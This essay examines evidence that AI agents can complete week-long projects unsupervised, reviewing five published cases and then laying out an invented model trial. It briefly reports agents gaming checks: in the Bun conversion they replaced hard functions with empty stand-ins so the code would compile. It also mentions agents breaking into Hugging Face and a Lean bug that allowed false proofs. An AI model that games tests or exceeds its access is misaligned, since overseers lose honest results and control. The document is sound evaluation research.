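In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, the engineer who ran the experiment, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Planner agents studied the code and created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor chose the project itself. Lin says only that projects of this kind usually take human teams months. He gives no cost for the browser, but says the agents used trillions of tokens towards a single goal. At an average of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars.

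*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without any human intervention. Outsiders who looked at the code found that the project's own automatic checks were failing and that it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor soon added instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a working window (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, but one tab had a garbled name and a huge plus icon appeared near Google's search button.

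It isn't clear whether agents or people made the repairs between the announcement and his test. If people did, they helped after delivery. A client would first have received a browser with failing checks and no instructions for starting it.

"From scratch" also leaves open how much of the browser the agents wrote. Willison takes the obvious display faults as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine. They could still have borrowed smaller parts, and the build instructions do fetch one component, ecma-rs, from a separate repository. Professionals borrow code, so a trial shouldn't forbid it. But the brief has to specify what the worker may borrow, because assembling a browser from existing parts could take a person far less time than writing every part.

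Nobody accepted the browser as a finished product. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". In a smaller project described in Lin's article, a long-running agent made video rendering in an upcoming Cursor product 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. That is a real acceptance of the work, but Cursor also ran the agent, and there is no estimate of how long the work would have taken a person. In a third project, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface toolkit to another. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin writes that it still needed careful review.

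### Carlini's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, and the model time cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

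Carlini chose the project, but cherry-picking is less likely because he was already using it to test earlier Claude 4 models, before any model could build a good compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, and that compiler couldn't compile any big real program.

He describes the agents as working without active human intervention, but by the stricter rule for a trial, he intervened several times. He watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old functions when they added new ones, so he built a system that tested every change before it could take effect.

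Carlini's most valuable help came when the agents tried to compile Linux. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard free compiler, to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler handled the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug. A client would expect a compiler expert to think of such a method. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim that no human intervened.

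The compiler also fell short of its brief, which asked for an optimising compiler with no dependencies. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a small piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60, so their compiler calls GCC for that piece, which Carlini describes as cheating. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. A strict client could have refused the compiler for either reason. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limits but did not fully succeed.

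Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). But he was not deciding whether to pay for the compiler.

Carlini says the $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he doesn't say how many hours that would have taken. At $65 an hour, $20,000 would buy less than eight weeks of one programmer's time, which seems too little for a compiler of this size. The comparison leaves out his own work, most of which went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

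### The conversion of Bun to Rust

Jarred Sumner needed the result of his project, which was to convert Bun from Zig to Rust. He created Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes with memory kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 working hours in total, to convert its 535,496 lines.

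In May 2026, agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 finished the translation in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. One agent translated a file, two others searched the translation for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, so that they wouldn't inherit its assumptions.

Sumner doesn't claim that the agents worked unsupervised. Before the run, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code. He then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and a few hours later the problem was gone.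 The tests would probably have exposed the stand-ins eventually, but by then other agents might have built on them.

The evidence of acceptance is much better than for the browser or the compiler. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in, and they make over a million checks. The Rust version passed them on all six platforms with no test skipped or deleted. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust source files in his installed copy. The database company Prisma, an outside customer, tested the Rust version against memory problems it had experienced with the old one, then launched a public beta on it.

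Continued use also revealed 19 faults that the conversion had introduced and the tests had missed. In Zig, the code inside a check called an assertion runs in every version of a program. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose is removed from the version users receive, and in one place it contained a necessary step. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke for some users, although it worked in the programmers' test version. Sumner reports that all 19 faults have been fixed. Engineers converting the code by hand would have introduced faults too, but there is no human conversion for comparison.

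The run cost about $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay. 6,000 hours at $65 an hour would cost $390,000, so the agents were probably cheaper even after adding Sumner's time and the later repairs. He also points out that his team would never have spent a year on the conversion, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

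Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set agents the task of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if no step is missing. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines, including the 29,511 theorems that the final proof depends on.

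Anthropic says only that Claude worked "largely autonomously", though people have described the run as eleven days of unattended work. Humans wrote none of the mathematics or Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally told the agents what to do first, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". These messages count as interventions because deciding what to do next is part of the job in a long project. They may have made little difference, since the agents kept a map of unproved statements and could choose their next task from it, but only a run without the messages could confirm that.

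The agents also failed in several earlier attempts, when they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, the platform that maintains the map. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible. Improving the scaffold between attempts is legitimate, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The successful run also drew on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code.

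Lean is hard to cheat but not infallible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean evaluate the same text in two ways, with different results. The security firm could use that contradiction to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers finished fixing the bug within five days. Anthropic had its own proof checked by a second program with an independently written core, and another tool confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement.

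Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the proof himself and looked for tricks. He had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so lines it found. He considers a hack extremely unlikely, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard is a strong judge for such a trial because he is an expert whose rival project gave him good reason to look for faults.

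But he and the checkers judged only whether the proof is correct, and a client might want more. Two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude what would keep its proof out of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. Claude answered that the proof was unreadable as mathematics, that about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeated statements from other files, and that the results were too specialised for general use. A client who had ordered a verified proof would accept this work, but Mathlib's maintainers would reject it.

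The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000 by applying Fable 5.1's list price to the six billion tokens the agents wrote. The estimate excludes the text they read. Buzzard's grant of £1 million over five years pays for different work, because his team is writing code for other mathematicians to reuse and, for now, takes some deep results from the 1980s as given.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether agents can rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and try example tests, but it has no internet access or human help. To succeed, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the agent never saw, which average 34% of the total. For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI uses 15 of the larger programs, has agents write each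 in two languages, and runs each task three times with a seven-day limit. The team also told agents to cheat if they could, and none managed to with the current scaffold.

In the most striking result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The paper estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At $65 an hour, two weeks of work would cost $5,200, so the agent would be cheaper even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded, not counting the cost of review.

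According to a footnote, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's rule. The failed test covers a rarely used command for changing dates, so most clients would presumably still accept the program.

Another run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI mentions it to show how large a budget the agents get, not as an example of a solved task.

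The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June, but that no model could do the most complex tasks. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the developers as saying that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The human times are the developers' estimates, and the high end of the estimate for gotree is more than eight times the low end. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, though it may have helped with some.

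### The five cases compared

| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Bun | Fermat proof | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Months for a team, by Lin's general remark | No figure | About 6,000 hours, estimated | Probably years | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, estimated |
| Open-endedness | Some, within published web standards | Internal design only | Very little, since the old program sets the behaviour | Very little, since the theorem and a proof were known | Internal design only |
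| Interventions | None, according to Cursor | New tests and a new method during the run | Close supervision | Occasional instructions on priorities | None |
| Outside acceptance | No | Expert review, but no client | Yes, by Prisma | Buzzard confirmed the proof, but it doesn't suit Mathlib | Hidden tests, but no client |
| Advance registration | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Public rules, but no registration reported |
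| Repeated attempts | One reported | One reported with Opus 4.6 | One reported | One success after several failures | Three per task |
| Cost | Not given | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $300,000 for output at list price | $251 for gotree |

None of the five runs was an open-ended project done without intervention and accepted by an outside client. The Bun run had a client but needed a supervisor. MirrorCode ran unsupervised, but it had no client and gave the agents no choice about what the program should do. The browser project left the most to the agents and produced the least finished product.

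### Tests, old programs and proof checkers

The successes cluster in projects where software can automatically reject bad work. Lean rejects an incomplete proof, and MirrorCode's agents could compare their output with the original program's. Sumner had a million checks and the old code, and Carlini had GCC and several test suites. The browser agents had copies of the web standards, which describe correct behaviour but can't test for it. Before Cursor's announcement, Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called the existing browser test suites the "cheat code" that would make it possible.

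Many of the remaining faults are in places that the checks didn't cover. Carlini's tests mostly checked whether programs compiled and ran correctly, and the compiler's output is correct but slow. Lean accepts repetitive proofs, and this one is full of repetition. Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

Such checks usually take people years to build. Bun's developers had been working on the program since 2021, and GCC is decades old. A charity that wants to know why its donors leave has no comparable way to check an answer.

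Still, these five projects can't show that agents need an automatic check. People who want to try hundreds of agents on a project will choose one with good tests, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the agents had succeeded. Much has also been written about compilers, browsers and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the agents may have succeeded because the work was familiar. And agents sometimes succeed without automatic checks, as on the Remote Labor Index, though most projects there are shorter than a week.

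An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Agents could rebuild the same programs twice, once with the example tests and the original program to compare against, and once with only the documentation. The hidden tests would determine success both times. If the success rate collapsed when agents had only the documentation, familiarity with the subject couldn't be the main reason they succeeded.

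### Has the limit been crossed for checkable work?

METR thinks part of this has been demonstrated, and titled its April notice *MirrorCode: Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks* (Rein, 2026). The gotree run supports this well. Nobody helped the agent, it couldn't have passed by copying the visible tests, and it cost far less than a person would have. Even if Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the human time were twice the true figure, gotree would still be a week's work. The Bun and Fermat projects were much larger, and their supervisors contributed a tiny part of the total effort. Firms also pay for this kind of work, since many want old programs rewritten in a newer language, and they won't mind that the project wasn't open-ended.

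Sceptics can reply that one near-perfect copy of gotree doesn't show that agents can usually do such work. MirrorCode's 56% success rate doesn't settle that, because it averages over programs of different sizes and the agents failed on the hardest. Even if all 25 programs were week-long, 56% would be 14 successes, which is weak evidence that agents succeed more often than not, since a fair coin comes up heads at least 14 times in 25 about a third of the time. The supervisors in the larger projects may still have been necessary, even if they did little. Carlini's idea of using GCC took one person a small part of two weeks, but 16 agents were stuck without it.

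It is still reasonable to believe that an agent has completed at least one week-long software project unsupervised, if a client would accept one failed test in 2,001. In that project, an existing program, gotree, defined the correct result. The evidence doesn't yet show that agents succeed at such projects more than half the time. It shows even less about open-ended projects, because gotree's original developers had already decided which commands biologists needed and what each one should do.

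## A worked trial from registration to verdict

The following trial is invented, including the agent, the clients and all the results. It tests whether one agent completes more than half of its week-long projects unsupervised, and whether the agent does as well as professionals.

### The plan

The organisers ask small firms and charities for jobs they are about to commission in five fields: software, data analysis, web design, market research and video. Two professionals in the field estimate the hours for each job, and the organisers keep it only if both estimates are at least 40. They deposit the list of the 600 remaining jobs, then use the next public lottery result as the seed for a random draw of eight jobs from each field. The professionals' time sheets later confirm that all 40 projects took at least 40 hours, with an average of 48.

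Each project gets three attempts by the agent and one by a hired professional. The agent's attempts run at the same time, so the plan numbers them in advance, and only attempt 1 counts toward the verdict. The plan also specifies the agent's exact version, a limit of 14 days and $2,500 of model use per attempt, and the results that would support each claim. The agent needs 26 accepted projects to rule out a true success rate of 50% and 37 to rule out 80%. To show that the agent matches the professionals, the results must rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points or more.

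### The results

Each client judges the agent's first attempt and the professional's work on the same day, without knowing who made which. The client sees the agent's other two attempts only after both verdicts are final, because three similar deliveries next to a different one would reveal which was the professional's.

Clients accept 31 of the agent's first attempts. The experts who give second opinions reverse two of the clients' decisions, one acceptance and one rejection, so the total stays at 31. The auditor finds no cheating, but the operator helped with two accepted attempts, once by restarting the scaffold after it crashed and once by telling the agent which folder contained the client's price list. Both attempts count as failures under the rules for interventions, which leaves 29.

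| Field | Agent's first attempts accepted | Accepted without help | Professionals' work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 of 8 | 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Data analysis | 7 of 8 | 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Web design | 7 of 8 | 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Market research | 6 of 8 | 5 | 7 of 8 |
| Video | 3 of 8 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Total | 31 of 40 | 29 (72.5%) | 34 (85%) |

An agent that succeeds half the time would complete 29 or more of 40 projects in only 0.3% of trials, so the 29 completions here rule out a success rate of 50% or lower. Ruling out a rate of 80% or lower would have taken at least 37.

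The agent succeeded in all three attempts on 18 projects, in two attempts on 14 projects, in one attempt on five projects, and in no attempts on three projects. For the 19 projects with mixed results, almost half of the total, whether the client got usable work depended on which attempt it received.

The professionals' success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than the agent's. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95% interval of about −5 to 30 points for this gap. Since both groups did the same projects, the analyst can also compare them project by project. On eight projects only the professional succeeded, and on three only the agent did. This comparison narrows the interval slightly, to between −3 and 28 points. By either method, the agent could be as good as the professionals or much worse. Forty projects were always likely to be too few to rule out a 15-point shortfall.

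An agent attempt costs $2,300 on average: $1,980 for the model and computing and $320 for preparation and review. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives about $3,170 per accepted project. A professional charges $2,400 on average, and the same $320 for preparation and review brings the cost to $2,720 per project, or $3,200 per accepted one. The $30 difference is not meaningful, because the agent's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%, which would put its cost per accepted project between about $2,700 and $4,100.

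### The verdict

These results justify the following verdict:

> We tested this version of the agent on 40 commissioned projects of at least 40 hours each, drawn at random from a registered list, eight from each of five fields. Clients accepted its first delivery, made without human help, on 29 of them (72.5%; 95% interval 56% to 85%). The agent therefore completes projects like those on the list, in this mix of fields, unsupervised more than half the time, but the trial does not show that it does so more than 80% of the time. Clients accepted professionals' work on 34 of the same projects (85%), and the trial does not show whether the agent matches them. The cost per accepted project was about the same for both. These findings are provisional until the inspection in six months.

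The wording is limited to "this version" because the next one may do better or worse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about one version of a model should not be applied to an updated version, or to a different use, without a new review.

The phrase "in this mix of fields" matters because the overall rate gives each field equal weight. If half of all jobs were videos and the other four fields shared the rest equally, the same results would give an acceptance rate of about 59%. The trial also can't support the claim that the agent succeeds more often than not in every field. In a single test, seven successes out of eight would be barely enough to rule out a 50% success rate, but testing five fields makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck, so each field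 needs stronger evidence. Only software, with eight out of eight, has it.

The main conclusion would still hold if the later inspection found serious faults in three accepted deliveries, leaving 26 successes, but not if it found them in four.

### How other ways of counting would change it

If the two helped projects counted, the agent's acceptance rate would be 77.5%, the gap to the professionals would shrink to 7.5 points, and each accepted project would cost about $2,970. The agent would still exceed 50% but not 80%, and "unsupervised" in the verdict would have to become "with occasional human help". The help makes little difference to the numbers here, but if clients had accepted only 27 first attempts, removing the same two would have left 25, one too few to exclude 50%.

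Reporting the best of three attempts would change the result much more. The agent succeeded at least once on 37 of the 40 projects, or 92.5%, which is enough to exclude 80% and is higher than the professionals' rate. A developer could truthfully announce that its agent had completed 37 of 40 week-long projects, and many readers would conclude that it was better than a professional. The verdict would have to be: "When clients could choose from three deliveries, they found an acceptable one on 37 of 40 projects." This wouldn't show that the agent outperformed the professionals, who had one attempt each. Three attempts at a project cost $6,900, so each accepted project would cost about $7,460, more than twice as much as a professional's.

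No field in this trial has more than eight projects, so the 29 successes can't all come from one field. But suppose the organisers had drawn from the whole list without dividing it by field and got 30 software projects and ten others. If the agent completed 29 of the software projects and none of the others, its overall success rate would still be 72.5%. The verdict would then be that the agent completes more than 80% of software projects like those on the list, and probably less than 26% of projects like the other ten, since it completed none of them. That is a stronger claim about software than the original trial supports, but it contradicts the claim that the agent can do week-long projects in general.

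Real successes cluster this way too. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Mazeika and colleagues found that the few projects agents completed were mostly audio and image work, along with report writing, data retrieval and interactive charts.

### Who does what

Five parties have separate jobs in the trial, and each could distort the result.

| Party | Job | Possible distortion | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
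| Developer | Supplies the agent | Tunes it to the projects, or changes or withdraws it during the trial | Doesn't see the briefs in advance, and signs a contract to keep the same version available |
| Operator | Runs the attempts and recruits the professionals | Rescues failing attempts, or recruits weak professionals | Software records all access to the agent, and clients choose from the professionals who apply |
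| Clients | Provide the projects and judge the work | Accept work out of kindness, or reject it because they suspect AI made it | Have money at stake and don't know who did the work |
| Analyst | Calculates the results | Chooses the method that gives the preferred answer | Writes the code in advance and knows the workers only as A and B |
| Auditor | Looks for help, cheating and wrong verdicts | Checks successes more closely than failures, or the reverse | Also checks a random sample of rejected work |

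The developer has the most to gain from a good result and often the most control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Organisers can buy access to a public model, but they still need the developer's promise not to change or withdraw it before the last attempt.

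Access can also end for reasons outside the developer's control. The Decoder reports that only 218 of Claude Fable 5's 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index could be evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. Its early score of 16.1% came from 35 successes in those 218 projects, and counting the 22 missing projects as failures lowered it to 14.6%. A registered plan should specify whether the main result excludes missing projects or counts them as failures.

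The auditor has to check enough rejected work to rule out errors that would substantially change the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI delivery that their evaluators had passed. Two of them also examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that wrongful rejections affected no more than 5.8% of cases. But the best agent's measured success rate was only 2.5%, so its true rate could still have been about three times as high.

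### What the trial costs and who should pay

The 120 agent attempts cost $276,000 and the 40 attempts by professionals cost $108,800, about $385,000 in total. The organisers' salaries, the audit and the later inspection would be extra. For comparison, the highest cost in Kapoor and colleagues' survey of ten real-world agent experiments is about $50,000 a year, for AI Village.

Of the $385,000, nearly half ($184,000) goes on the agent's second and third attempts, which don't affect the main result. That money would pay for 36 more projects, each with one agent attempt and one professional. With 76 projects instead of 40, the margin of error on the gap between the agent and the professionals would fall from about 18 points to 13. More projects would be a better use of the money for organisers who mainly want to compare the two.

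A developer could easily afford the trial, but paying for it directly would give the other parties a reason to please the developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and its result, but the companies might still collectively prefer lenient evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends further protections, including public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It also notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it. The analyst and the auditor should at least disclose any such shares, and preferably have none.

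### Who could run it

Several existing organisations could run parts of this trial. Scale Labs has trained evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, and the Center for AI Safety says developers can ask Scale Labs to evaluate a model. Scale Labs could act as the operator if it recruited real clients and disclosed any business it does with the developer. Epoch AI could also be the operator, since Hong and colleagues have tested agents on its staff's work, but it would need outside clients. Kapoor and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, have the most relevant experience of recording interventions. They plan to test agents on complex software engineering and AI research next.

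METR would be a natural auditor, because it already looks for cheating in its own tests and has worked inside two AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The auditor of 120 week-long attempts could easily have too much material as well, so the contract should guarantee access to the logs and enough time for people to read the decisive ones.

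Governments could also organise a trial. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, works on shared methods for evaluating advanced AI and publishes guidance for outside evaluators. Its members could agree on one plan and each recruit clients at home, which would also show whether the result holds in more than one country.

New laws will help less. In September 2026 California created an official designation for independent organisations that evaluate AI, but the law doesn't require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues note that most such laws and proposals focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Regulators are therefore unlikely to demand proof that an agent can design a website alone. A trial will probably need a developer that volunteers, or funders willing to test a public model without the developer's help.
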